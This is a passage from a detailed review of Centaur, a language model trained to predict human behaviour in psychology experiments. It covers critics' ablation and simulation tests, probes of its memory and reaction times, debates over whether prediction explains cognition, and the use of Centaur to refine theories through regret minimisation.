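On these tasks, Centaur's lead over the cognitive model is not evidence that it used the stimuli or payoffs. On the other 18, it needs more than the history of past choices to outperform the cognitive model. The claim that Centaur may be "insensitive" to psychological tasks is too strong, since removing the task content made its predictions worse on all 27 tasks.

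Three of the eight wins are among the four tasks that Liu and Ding selected, and only five are among the other 22. Studying just those four tasks was therefore likely to make the choice history look more powerful than it usually is.

Liu and Ding's explanation is weakest for the garden task, their own example. When Oh and Gobet tested Centaur on this task, it scored 0.49 with or without the instruction, but fell to chance level when they masked the trees and points. The key presses were still there, so a pattern in them cannot have produced the score of 0.49. Centaur must have used the descriptions of the trees, the payoffs or both. Without the content, it lost about three quarters of its advantage in multiple-cue judgement and about 40% in Liu and Ding's other two tasks.

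A model can use the content of a task without understanding the task. Oh and Gobet masked stimuli and feedback together, so their results do not show which one Centaur needed. In the garden task, a model could find the most similar earlier tree and predict that the person will respond the same way. Such a model would fall to chance when the trees were masked, as Centaur did, even if it had never used the points.

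## Letting the model act without human choices to follow

The tests described so far scored Centaur on predicting real people's choices. Binz and colleagues also let it complete whole sessions on its own, which they call open-loop simulations. The transcript starts with the task instruction and the first trial. Centaur picks a key, and the researchers add that key and its payoff to the transcript as if a participant had pressed it. Centaur then makes its next choice from a history that contains only its own behaviour. They say this is arguably "a much stronger test" than prediction.

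### How a good predictor can be a bad participant

Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference using the rule mentioned earlier, which repeats the last choice, and a reversal-learning task with two slot machines. Machine 1 pays out 80% of the time and machine 2 pays out 20%. After 50 trials the odds swap without warning, and the participant has to notice and switch machines.

Suppose someone plays machine 1 for the first 50 trials, needs five more to notice the change, and plays machine 2 for the remaining 45. This person repeats the previous choice on 98 of 99 occasions. A rule that always gives a repeat a probability of 99% would have an NLL of

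−(98 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01) / 99 = 0.06

compared with 0.69 for random guessing. The rule mispredicts only the switch and is right again on the next trial, because the transcript now shows the person pressing the other key.

When the same rule plays alone, it starts on a random machine and stays there for about 100 trials on average. Payoffs have no effect on it, so it is as likely to be on the worse machine as on the better one, both before and after the reversal. It can expect to win 50% of the time, the same as someone pressing keys at random, while the participant can expect to win 77%. The rule predicted well only because it was following choices the participant had learned to make.

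### The simulations in the Nature paper

Binz and colleagues had Centaur make its own choices in three experiments. One was the horizon task, a series of short games with two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four choices of each game, and the participant then gets either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine makes more sense with six choices left, because the participant can use what they learn in the remaining choices.

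Centaur earned 54.12 points on average (SD = 2.89), and people earned 52.78 (SD = 2.90). The researchers used an equivalence test to check whether the difference was reliably smaller than a margin they chose, 3 points in either direction, and the result was significant (P = 0.02).

That margin is generous, since it is slightly larger than the standard deviation among people. The P-value implies a standard error of about 0.8, so the true difference could plausibly be between roughly zero and 2.9 points in Centaur's favour. Whether this counts as similar depends on what a player with no strategy would earn, which the paper does not mention. If the two machines together average about 50 points, a player pressing keys at random would also score within 3 points of the human mean.

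The team also estimated an "information bonus", the number of points by which a player seems to overvalue the machine they know less about. Centaur's bonus was similar to people's. Binz and colleagues note that many language models show no preference for the less familiar option.

In the two-step task, the researchers looked at the mix of learning strategies. Suppose a participant's spaceship makes one of its rare flights to the planet the other ship usually visits, and the participant finds treasure there. Model-free learners repeat whatever worked, so they take the same ship again. Model-based learners plan, so they take the other ship, which usually flies there. Some people use one strategy, some the other and some a mixture, and Centaur's simulated sessions showed the same range.

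This is a better result than matching an average, because a model could match the average by mixing the two strategies in every session. The simulated participants had no personal histories to set them apart, so if they all received the same instruction, the differences between them must have come from chance events early in each session, after which Centaur continued in the style it had started with.

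The third experiment was a social prediction game based on four economic games. Participants guessed the choices of either human players or an artificial agent whose choices had matching statistics. In the original study, people were better at predicting other people than the agent. Centaur, playing as a participant, correctly guessed 64% of the human responses and 35% of the artificial ones. Binz and colleagues count the low score as a success because people also struggled to predict the agent.

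If each guess had only two possible answers, 35% accuracy would be below the 50% expected by chance. Centaur's errors would then be systematic, perhaps because it kept predicting that the agent would behave like a person.

The 64% measures only how often Centaur correctly guessed other players' moves in this game. Live Science presented it as Centaur's general accuracy in *New AI system can 'predict human behavior in any situation'* (2025) and again in its May 2026 article.

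*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on validating simulated participants, classifies the open-loop simulations as "qualitative pattern checking". The description fits the two-step result, which rests on comparing two distributions in a graph. The horizon task and the social game also have statistical tests, but the social game's test compares Centaur's two accuracies with each other rather than with people's.

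### Three tasks from a second team

Namazova and colleagues wanted to know whether Centaur could stand in for human participants. They compare such a stand-in to AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins without modelling how they fold. A simulated participant could likewise be useful without explaining anything about the mind, as long as it behaves like a real one. They thank Binz for advice on using and evaluating Centaur, so basic misuse of the model is unlikely to explain their results.

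The team tested both prediction and open-loop behaviour in three tasks. In the simulations they drew each response at random according to Centaur's probabilities.

| Task | In Centaur's training data | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | a version with several reversals | 32 runs of a simulated learner |
| Horizon task | yes | 31 people |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | no | 75 people, from a sample of 375 |

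In the reversal learning task, Centaur predicted the human choices better than Llama did, but adapted only weakly when it played alone. In some runs, it settled on machine 1 early and stayed there after the odds had swapped. In others, it switched between the machines at rates of 40% to 60%, which looks like random choice. Llama's simulated sessions showed a clearer reversal.

The rule of succession from the previous section, which estimates how often someone repeats a choice, shows how such runs could arise. When it predicts a person, its estimate settles near that person's actual rate of repeating. When it plays alone, it learns from its own choices, so a few early repeats make further repeats more likely. In this process, known as Pólya's urn, every number of repeats from 0 to 50 is equally likely after 50 opportunities. About 12% of runs therefore repeat at least 45 times, while others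 repeat about half the time and look random. Centaur is far more complex than this rule and did react to payoffs in some runs. But the example shows that the same learning that makes a model good at predicting people's habits can also make it keep repeating its own early choices.

The choices used as the standard in this task came from a Rescorla–Wagner learner, the reinforcement-learning model described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.5, not from people. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, two losses in a row cut this learner's estimate of the good machine from 0.8 to 0.2, level with the bad one. Real people may well be slower, so Centaur could have done worse than the learner partly because it adapts at a more human pace. That would not explain the runs in which it never switched, since Namazova and colleagues cite evidence that people and animals reverse their choices within several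 trials.

The comparison with Llama has a problem too. According to the supplement, the team used the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, whereas Centaur was built from the base version. Instruct models may be better at winning points when told to, so Llama's clearer reversal does not show that training on Psych-101 destroyed an ability the base model had.

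In the horizon task, Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a Rescorla–Wagner model did, on a test set of only six participants. When it played on its own, it showed no horizon effect: unlike people, it did not explore more when it had six free choices than when it had one. People also choose the better machine more often as a six-choice game goes on, because they move from exploring to using what they have found, but Centaur did not improve comparably.

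**The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test.** Participants match each card to one of four key cards by colour, shape or number. Nobody tells them which feature counts, and it changes from time to time. The four key cards are one red triangle (A), two green stars (B), three yellow crosses (C) and four blue balls (D). The paper's example begins like this:

| Card | Choice | Feature matched | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
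| one blue cross | A | number | switch |
| four yellow triangles | C | colour | switch |
| three red stars | B | shape | repeat |
| three red balls | ? | | |

The feedback has ruled out number and colour and confirmed shape, so the next answer should be D. A participant makes a perseveration error by keeping the same feature after being told to switch, and a set-loss error by abandoning it after being told to repeat. People do well on the test but make some errors of both kinds. Centaur made substantially more of both and was less accurate than people.

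A specialised cognitive model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and also behaved more like people when the models played without human choices to follow. It had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to the other 300 people in the same study, while Centaur had never seen the task. The situation was reversed on Maggie's farm, where the cognitive model had to use parameters from a different experiment. But the comparison between Centaur and the people does not depend on the cognitive model, and a simulated participant is most useful for experiments nobody has run yet.

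The card-sorting result fits a pattern in *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models reproduce the spread of answers in a group of people. Centaur did worse when people mostly agreed and better when their answers varied more. Models trained to follow instructions did best when people clearly agreed. Once the feedback in the card-sorting test makes the rule clear, most people choose the same card, so a simulator that spreads its choices too widely makes too many errors.

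Namazova and colleagues used only three tasks and mostly compared curves and averages without formal tests. Their strongest evidence is qualitative. Centaur reproduced the reversal weakly and in only some of its runs, and it did not reproduce the horizon effect, although these are the phenomena the tasks were designed to measure.

### Two verdicts on the horizon task

Binz and colleagues concluded that Centaur behaves like people in the horizon task, but Namazova and colleagues concluded that it does not. Both can be right because they looked at different features of the simulated sessions.

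The Nature paper reports average reward, which says little about the order of good and bad choices. Suppose that in games with six free choices, a person's chance of picking the better machine rises steadily, while a model's stays the same:

| Free choice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60% | 64% | 68% | 72% | 76% | 80% | 70% |
| Model | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

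If the machines pay 60 and 50 points on average, both players earn 57 points per choice. An equivalence test on reward would find no difference between them, even though only the person improves during a game. Namazova and colleagues plotted the equivalent of the two rows, so they could see a difference that doesn't show in the last column.

The information bonus has a similar weakness. People give the unfamiliar machine a larger bonus in long games than in short ones. A player who gave it the same bonus in both might match people's average but would show no horizon effect. Binz and colleagues report a similar overall level of exploration but do not compare the two game lengths in the text.

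The teams may also have used different participants, since Psych-101 contains several data sets from this task. Calculating both sets of statistics from the same simulated sessions would be a direct check. Until someone does that, the horizon effect is the more relevant measure, because the experiment tests whether people explore more when they have more choices left. A psychologist who tried the design on Centaur first would have seen plausible scores but no horizon effect, and might have abandoned a good experiment.

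### Long digit lists and one-millisecond responses

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, led a group that looked for inhuman behaviour in Centaur. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model "produces wildly implausible behaviour" in response to simple experimental manipulations, absurd instructions or both. The group attributes this to the model's lack of basic limits that constrain human cognition.

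For their memory test, Bowers and colleagues used digit span, in which a participant repeats a list of digits. Centaur had predicted people well on lists of the lengths used in its evaluation, so they gave it longer ones. According to Peters (2025), in *Computational Cognitive Science*, a University of Edinburgh lecture that summarises the second version of the preprint, Centaur could retain lists of up to 64 items perfectly. It either retained a list completely or lost all of it, whereas a person who cannot repeat a long list will usually still remember some of the digits.

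Cathleen O'Grady's news story for *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (2025), also covered the tests. The full text, which Kritik Bakis (2025) republished, gives the model's limit as 256 digits, compared with about seven for people. This figure and the earlier one may come from different versions of the test, but both are far beyond ordinary human memory.

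The likely reason is that Centaur still has the whole list in its input when it answers, so it can copy the digits, as any language model can. A participant sees or hears each digit only once and has to remember it. To behave like a person, Centaur would need to have learned from Psych-101 how often people get lists of each length wrong, and to apply this to longer lists.

How researchers choose Centaur's answers from its probabilities also affects the result. Suppose Centaur gives the correct digit a probability of 90% at every position. If researchers always take the most probable digit, it will recall a list of any length perfectly. If they draw each digit at random according to the probabilities, it will get a seven-digit list right 48% of the time and a 64-digit list right 0.1% of the time. To get a 64-digit list right half the time with random draws, it would have to give each correct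 digit a probability of about 98.9%. Perfect recall is therefore much stronger evidence of inhuman memory if Centaur's answers were drawn at random.

Bowers and colleagues went further and told the model to have a perfect memory. Bowers told *Science* that they could also prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond in a test of reaction time. People need around 200 milliseconds to react to even a simple signal. The 1 millisecond was a response time Centaur gave in its text output, not a measurement of how fast the software ran.

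Binz and his colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these tests. When the Nature paper came out, Binz said the model "needs to be externally validated by the research community", according to Whalen's article in The Debrief, *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*. Binz also called it "probably the worst version of Centaur that we will ever have". Neither remark is about the memory or reaction-time results.

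### Whether the probes were fair

The reaction-time test is the easiest to dismiss. Centaur's developers predicted response times from the uncertainty of its choice predictions rather than by asking the model for a number. Asking it for a time in milliseconds therefore tests an ability they had not claimed to build in that form. Telling it to respond at an impossible speed is even further from anything in an ordinary experiment.

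The memory test is harder to dismiss. The Nature paper lists digit span among the tasks in Psych-101, along with other short-term memory tests, and reports that Centaur predicted people's behavior on it better than the baseline did. The test changes only the length of the lists, which psychologists commonly do, and people's performance on long lists is easy to anticipate. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* warns that nobody has tested whether models of this kind extrapolate reliably to conditions with more extreme outcomes than those in Psych-101. The results with longer digit lists suggest that Centaur does not extrapolate reliably.

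The probes are also hard to dismiss as outside Centaur's claimed scope. According to the Nature abstract, Centaur can predict and simulate what people do in "any experiment expressible in natural language". A request to repeat 64 digits is such an experiment, with or without an instruction to remember everything perfectly. These tests would be much weaker evidence against a claim limited to experiments similar to those in Psych-101, but the horizon task, which was in the training data, would still challenge it.

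The probes seem to conflict with Liu and Ding's experiment, in which Centaur did not obey the J rule. Bowers and colleagues criticise Centaur for behaving implausibly under absurd instructions, but its 1-millisecond response suggests that a prompt can control what it produces. The results may differ because a model without human choices to follow has no record of a disobedient participant that could outweigh the instruction.

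Both criticisms can still be valid, because people can follow some of these instructions but not others. A participant can press J every time when told to, but will try and fail to remember 64 digits perfectly or to respond in a millisecond. A convincing simulation of a participant would have to follow the first kind of instruction and fail at the second, which requires some representation of what people are able to do.

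This matters most for "in silico prototyping", the use that Binz and colleagues propose. Researchers would try out experimental designs on Centaur to find the one with the largest effect, to reduce the number of participants they need, or to estimate the chance of detecting an effect. All three depend on simulated behaviour, and the designs worth trying will often go beyond existing experiments. If a psychologist used Centaur to compare memory for lists of 10, 20 and 40 digits, the model might recall every list perfectly and show no effect of length.

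## Whether predicting behaviour explains the mind

Several groups of cognitive scientists argue that Centaur would not explain how the mind works even if it used every word of its instructions and behaved like a person in every simulation. Their objections concern what a theory is, so better ablation results would not resolve them. Centaur's makers reply that a model that predicts behaviour well can help people find theories, and they have tried this on one experiment.

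### A model without a theory

Bowers and colleagues, who ran the digit-span and reaction-time tests, argue that Centaur's makers did not put it through severe tests, that it lacks the basic limits of human cognition, and that even a version with human-like limits would offer no clear theoretical insight. They write that "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation," and cognitive scientists mainly want explanatory theories.

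A severe test is one that a model would probably fail if it were wrong about the point at issue. Average NLL is a poor test of this kind because the effects that separate one theory from another may appear on only a few trials. Suppose that on one trial in twenty, people choose a particular option 80% of the time, and a model that misses this effect gives both options 50%. The model's NLL is 0.19 worse on average for those trials, but only 0.01 worse over the whole session. The Nature paper puts Centaur's average lead over the cognitive models at 0.13, so Centaur could keep nearly all of that lead and still miss the effect an experiment was designed to find, as it does with the horizon effect.

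The objection about theoretical insight rests on the premises that a model can predict well without explaining anything and that the field's main goal is explanation. The reversal-learning example supports the first premise, because the rule that always repeats the last choice predicts people almost perfectly there but contains nothing about rewards. Centaur's makers also accept the second premise. Together, the premises show that good predictions do not make Centaur an explanation, but they leave open whether it could help researchers find one.

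### The argument from mechanism

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr and eight colleagues start from the premise that a theory of cognition has to describe mechanisms, the parts and operations of the mind that produce behaviour. Because Centaur describes none, they conclude that in its present form it cannot lead to a unified theory of cognition, and leads instead to a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

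They prefer cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar. These are computer programs that specify how memory, learning and decisions work, and apply the same mechanisms to many tasks. The Nature study's baselines did not include any cognitive architectures.

The premise that a theory must describe mechanisms is stricter than the field's practice. Prospect theory predicts a person's choice from payoffs and odds without describing the steps by which the person reaches it, and psychologists still call it a theory. Orr and colleagues themselves include "rational" models, which derive behaviour from a person's goals and environment, among the field's accepted approaches. But unlike Centaur, prospect theory offers a short set of claims that someone can read, dispute and change one at a time.

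Orr and colleagues also argue that a theory must rule out some possible behaviour. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could reproduce such data if someone trained it on them. This is a fair objection to the training method, but it applies less to the trained model, which gives low probabilities to many things a person might do and can therefore be wrong.

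Psychologists can learn less from an error by Centaur than from an error by the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If people's estimates moved away from payoffs instead of towards them, psychologists would know which idea in the rule was wrong. If Centaur predicted at chance level, the fault could lie in the training data, the fine-tuning, the network's design or any of its 70 billion parameters. This is why the paper's title is a phrase that the physicist Wolfgang Pauli used for ideas too unclear to be tested. The phrase fits Centaur as a theory but not as a predictor, because its predictions can be clearly wrong. Centaur fails to reproduce the horizon effect, for example, but that error doesn't refute any particular claim about the mind.

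The two sides also disagree about how many of Newell's twelve criteria for a unified theory Centaur meets. Its makers judge that it meets nine, while Orr and colleagues judge that the trained model clearly meets only three. They argue that it does not learn from its environment, because its parameters no longer change. Its predictions do, however, adapt as a transcript grows. One of the three criteria they grant is the use of language, which Liu and Ding's results call into question. Because Orr and colleagues grant this criterion, their case against Centaur does not depend on whether it follows instructions.

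They add that Centaur and the participants did slightly different experiments. In a task where people must press a key for one colour and do nothing for another, participants saw the colours on a screen and had to react quickly, while Centaur received a written description of each trial. Binz and colleagues have not given people the written version to check whether they behave the same way. If people behaved differently, Centaur's predictions would describe the original task, but it would be harder to argue that Centaur goes through the same process as someone doing it.

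### Equal outputs and different processes

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, describe an error that they call the ascription fallacy. It consists in observing that a person and a machine produce the same output, and then explaining the machine's output with the theory that explains the person's. An aeroplane and a bird both fly, but the aeroplane does not flap its wings. (LAPITHS is their framework for judging such cases, named after the people who fought the centaurs in Greek myth.)

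The argument's main premise, that many different internal processes can produce the same behaviour, is true. But it applies to every model in psychology, including the reinforcement-learning models that Da Pelo and colleagues use as their standard. A good fit to behaviour is weak evidence for any particular process, and researchers need other evidence to choose between processes that fit equally well.

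Da Pelo and colleagues also accuse Centaur's makers of assuming functionalism without defending it. Functionalism, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced in 1960, is the view that a mental state is defined by its role, whatever it is made of. That role includes its relations to other mental states as well as to inputs and outputs, so a functionalist in this sense would also deny that matching outputs is sufficient. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the view they object to is closer to behaviourism.

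It is less clear that Centaur's makers hold this view. They write that the model can "capture human cognition", and they present its match with brain activity as a form of alignment. But in BBC Science Focus' *This ‘digital brain’ could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, Binz said only that events inside the model "might be, to some extent, capturing actual cognitive processes". Readers of the Nature paper are at real risk of committing the fallacy, whether or not its authors did.

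To measure how plausible Centaur is as a model of the mind, Da Pelo and colleagues gave it a score between 0 and 1 on the two-step task, the game with spaceships and planets. Half of the score depends on internal structure, a quarter on the range of abilities and a quarter on the match with human performance. For structure, they required four features:

- learning step by step from feedback (weight 1/3)
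- planning by combining the odds of reaching each planet with the value of what is there (1/3)
- keeping information in memory between a choice and its outcome (1/6)
- a limited memory capacity (1/6)

Centaur received credit only for keeping information in memory. It scored 0.17 for structure, 0.37 for range and 0.96 for performance, which gives a weighted total of 0.42. Changing the weights by 30% in either direction gave totals between 0.32 and 0.51.

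The score depends more on the yes-or-no marks than on the weights. Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur no credit for planning because its network has no explicit table of where the ships go. They acknowledge that it produces behaviour consistent with planning, but they did not examine its internal activity for an equivalent calculation. If someone found one and changed that mark, their formulas would give a total of 0.59, above the whole range they report. The planning and learning requirements also come from an existing theory of the task. A model that used a different, more accurate mechanism would also fail them, so the score partly measures agreement with that theory.

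Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether other language models could match Centaur's predictions without its training. They gave five general models the task instructions, along with retrieved text about the task's reward scheme. The models' NLLs ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the cognitive model. The best of them, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, was not significantly worse than Centaur (P = 0.095).

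This comparison is weak. The team estimated probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times, whereas Centaur's come directly from the network. More seriously, the retrieved text included information about the reward on the current trial, which a participant learns only after choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, Maverick's NLL rose to 0.669 and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 0.688, close to the 0.693 of a coin toss. The experiment therefore does not show that Centaur's success is easy to reproduce, although their philosophical argument does not depend on that result.

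Their objection to the response-time result is better. Binz and colleagues predicted response times from the uncertainty in Centaur's choice probabilities. Any model that estimated those probabilities well would also estimate the uncertainty well, so the result largely repeats the finding that Centaur predicts choices and is not separate evidence about the process behind them.

### What the makers claim

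According to *Not Even Wrong*, the 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. Binz and colleagues are more cautious in the Nature paper. They call a model that predicts behaviour in a wide range of settings a "first step" towards a unified theory, and leave translating Centaur into such a theory to future research.

The New York Times (2025) published the reactions of four outside scientists on the day the Nature paper appeared. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, called Centaur "pretty impressive" and said it was the first model that could do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject". The newspaper described him as not involved in the study, but the Nature paper lists him among its peer reviewers. Ilia Sucholutsky, a computer scientist at New York University, said Centaur did "significantly better than classical cognitive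 models".

Olivia Guest of Radboud University argued that Centaur's predictions reveal little about the mind because its makers did not use a theory of cognition to build it. Guest called prediction "a red herring" in this context. Gary Lupyan of Indiana University similarly said that the goal is understanding rather than prediction.

These views are mostly compatible, since Sucholutsky was talking about performance and Guest and Lupyan about explanation. Poldrack's comparison with a human subject goes further, and the later simulations count against it. Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory, "at least not out of the box", and hoped it could serve as a benchmark for new ones.

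Binz also hopes to learn from the model's internal activity, which researchers can record completely, unlike a brain's. Jeffrey Bowers argues that the processes inside Centaur differ too much from human ones to teach us about human cognition, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Samuel Forbes, a developmental scientist at Durham University, made a similar point to BBC Science Focus, comparing the project to teaching a robot to play the cello and then studying the robot to learn about cellists. Binz accepted that Centaur is "insanely complicated" and hard to analyse, but said the same of the brain.

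Part of this disagreement concerns what philosophers of science call reliabilism. According to *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025), reliabilists hold that scientists may use a model whose workings they cannot see if it has a good record of accuracy, while their opponents also want to know how it works. The reliabilist position suits Centaur best when researchers use it as an instrument, as a doctor can use a thermometer without knowing how it was made. It would justify trusting Centaur only where someone has checked its record. Binz told BBC Science Focus that Centaur "eventually" breaks down as experiments become less like those in Psych-101, and that researchers have to check it case by case.

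### Scientific regret minimisation

The cello robot could still be useful. If it predicted where cellists slow down and a theory of musical timing did not, someone could study those passages to improve the theory. Centaur's makers propose using it this way, through scientific regret minimisation, a method that Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths introduced in 2020.

The method addresses a common difficulty. When a theory fails to predict a choice, the theory may be missing something, or the person may have chosen at random. The data alone often cannot show which. A black-box predictor helps because it can predict only the part of behaviour that follows some pattern. For each choice, the researcher calculates

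gap = ln p(predictor) − ln p(theory)

where each p is the probability given to the option the person chose. If the theory gave that option 30% and the predictor gave it 90%, the gap is 1.10, and the choice deserves attention. If the predictor gave it only 35%, the gap is 0.15, and the choice was probably hard for anyone to predict. The researcher looks for what the choices with the largest gaps have in common, revises the theory, and repeats the process.

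Such a predictor normally needs a very large data set from the experiment being studied. Centaur had already been trained on data from many experiments, so Binz and colleagues could apply the method to a study with fewer than 100 participants.

### The product-choice example

In that study, participants chose between two products. Four experts had rated each product positive or negative, and participants knew that the experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, respectively. The original researchers had considered three strategies. People might count the positive ratings, weight each rating by the expert's accuracy, or follow the most accurate expert who rated the products differently.

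Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model trained to reason step by step, to explain the participants' behaviour. One of its suggestions was that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. The team turned this into a formula and compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here L is the probability that the model gives to all the choices together, and k is the number of parameters fitted to the data. A lower AIC is better, and each extra parameter costs 2 points. (Binz and colleagues evidently did not charge Centaur for its 70 billion parameters, which is reasonable because they had not fitted any of them to these participants.)

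| Model | AIC |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's strategy | 181.7 |
| Centaur | 72.5 |
| Readable model revised with Centaur's help | 71.7 |

DeepSeek-R1's strategy predicted people's choices better than the three original ones but much worse than Centaur. The researchers inspected the ten choices with the largest gaps between the strategy and Centaur. In all ten, the participant had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, which a more accurate expert had recommended. People evidently gave weight to the better experts even when the products were not tied on positive ratings.

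The team replaced the tie-break rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The counting strategy gives each of the four ratings a weight of 1. The best-expert strategy gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the first outweighs the other three together. A number σ between 0 and 1, fitted to each person, sets the weight of the best-expert strategy in the average.

One of the ten choices shows how this works. The first and fourth experts liked product A, and the second, third and fourth liked product B. Counting favours B by 3 to 2. Following the best expert favours A by 1.125 to 0.875. The combined advantage of A is

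0.25σ − 1 × (1 − σ) = 1.25σ − 1

which is positive if σ is above 0.8. The revised model can therefore predict that a person with σ at 0.9 will choose A, as the participant did, while someone with σ at 0.5 will choose B.

The method succeeded in giving Binz and colleagues a readable formula that fits as well as Centaur. But the evidence comes from at most about ten people, because they used only the held-out participants. They also appear to have measured the revised model's fit on the same choices that suggested the revision. New participants would provide a better test.

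Their psychological conclusion is less secure than the model's fit. They write that people combine simple strategies rather than weighting the ratings by accuracy, but an average of two sets of weights is itself a set of weights. With σ at 0.3, the four ratings get weights of 1, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.74. Weighting by accuracy gives almost the same values, 1, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.67, when the first is set to 1. The revised model may fit better simply because it allows some people to favour the best expert more than others do. Both descriptions use the same formula, so the AIC cannot distinguish between them. Da Pelo and colleagues raise the same problem about Centaur, and making the model readable did not remove it.

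In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) later used a language model for the revision step. They report that the resulting models predicted people's choices at the noise ceiling and were still readable. This demonstration also used a choice between options with several attributes, so the method has yet to be shown useful for studying memory, planning or learning.

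### Centaur as an estimate of the noise ceiling

Oh and Gobet propose a more modest role for Centaur and the smaller models they trained. They say these models are not theories of cognition, because they specify no mechanism and do not explain how a choice comes about. Researchers can instead use them to estimate the noise ceiling and so see how much a theory could still improve.

On the simple reward-learning task, Centaur predicted people's choices only slightly better than the cognitive model, which suggests that the theory already captures most of what is predictable in them. On multiple-cue judgement, Centaur predicted much better, so people are far more predictable than the theory implies. Regret minimisation uses the gaps in accuracy between the two models on individual choices.

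In an earlier study, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the board game 4-in-a-row. With this much data, they could compare the networks with a cognitive model of how people search for good moves and find systematic failures in the cognitive model that nobody could have detected from the raw data.

"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, however, because people are at least as predictable as a predictor's score indicates, and a better predictor might score higher. Centaur cannot have reached the ceiling on the grammar task, since a table of response frequencies beat it. Oh and Gobet's models scored similarly on held-out participants, but this may reflect their shared training data and objective rather than a limit on how predictable people are. Oh and Gobet accept that this form of training may miss some of the structure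 in people's choices. They also restrict their proposal to the kinds of experiment in Psych-101, because their models differed widely on new kinds.

### When the gaps are habits

Both uses depend on what information the predictor relies on. A good predictor will use a person's tendency to repeat choices. If the theory under study has no term for repetition, the largest gaps between its predictions and the predictor's may be unrelated to the process the theory describes.

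Suppose a theory of gambling assigns a probability of 50% to a person's choice, and Centaur assigns it 80% because the person keeps pressing the same key. The difference in log-likelihood (using natural logs) is 0.47. A researcher who took this difference as evidence about attitudes to risk might add a new psychological term to the theory when a term for habit would do. A complete account of behaviour would include habits, but most theories of gambling are about other things.

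Xie and Zhu attribute much of Centaur's advantage to such sequences of choices. Without access to people's earlier choices, Centaur did no better than the cognitive models on gambles and delayed payments. This problem does not seem to affect the product-choice example. The revised model has no term for earlier choices but still fits as well as Centaur, which would be unlikely if Centaur's lead had come from people's habit of repeating choices.

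For other tasks, a researcher could check whether habit explains the gaps by adding two terms to the theory, one for repeating the last choice and one for how often the person has used each key. The researcher would fit both terms to each participant and recalculate the gaps. Any that disappear were probably due to habit.

The researcher could also run Centaur twice, once with the full transcript and once in the history-only format that Oh and Gobet designed. This splits each gap into a part that the history can account for and a part that needs the content of the task. Here are two invented choices with the same total gap:

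| | Theory | History only | Full transcript | Gap from history | Gap from content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 30% | 75% | 80% | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Choice 2 | 30% | 35% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.83 |

The first choice mainly suggests a habit, while the second is worth studying for the theory's account of the task. The split is approximate, because the history can contain information about payoffs and Centaur was not trained on such shortened transcripts.

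A new experiment would be more convincing than either calculation. If researchers randomly change which key stands for which option, a habit of pressing one key and a preference for one option lead to different choices. They can then use the revised theory alone to predict what new participants will choose. If those predictions hold, they support the theory regardless of how Centaur was used to find the original gap.
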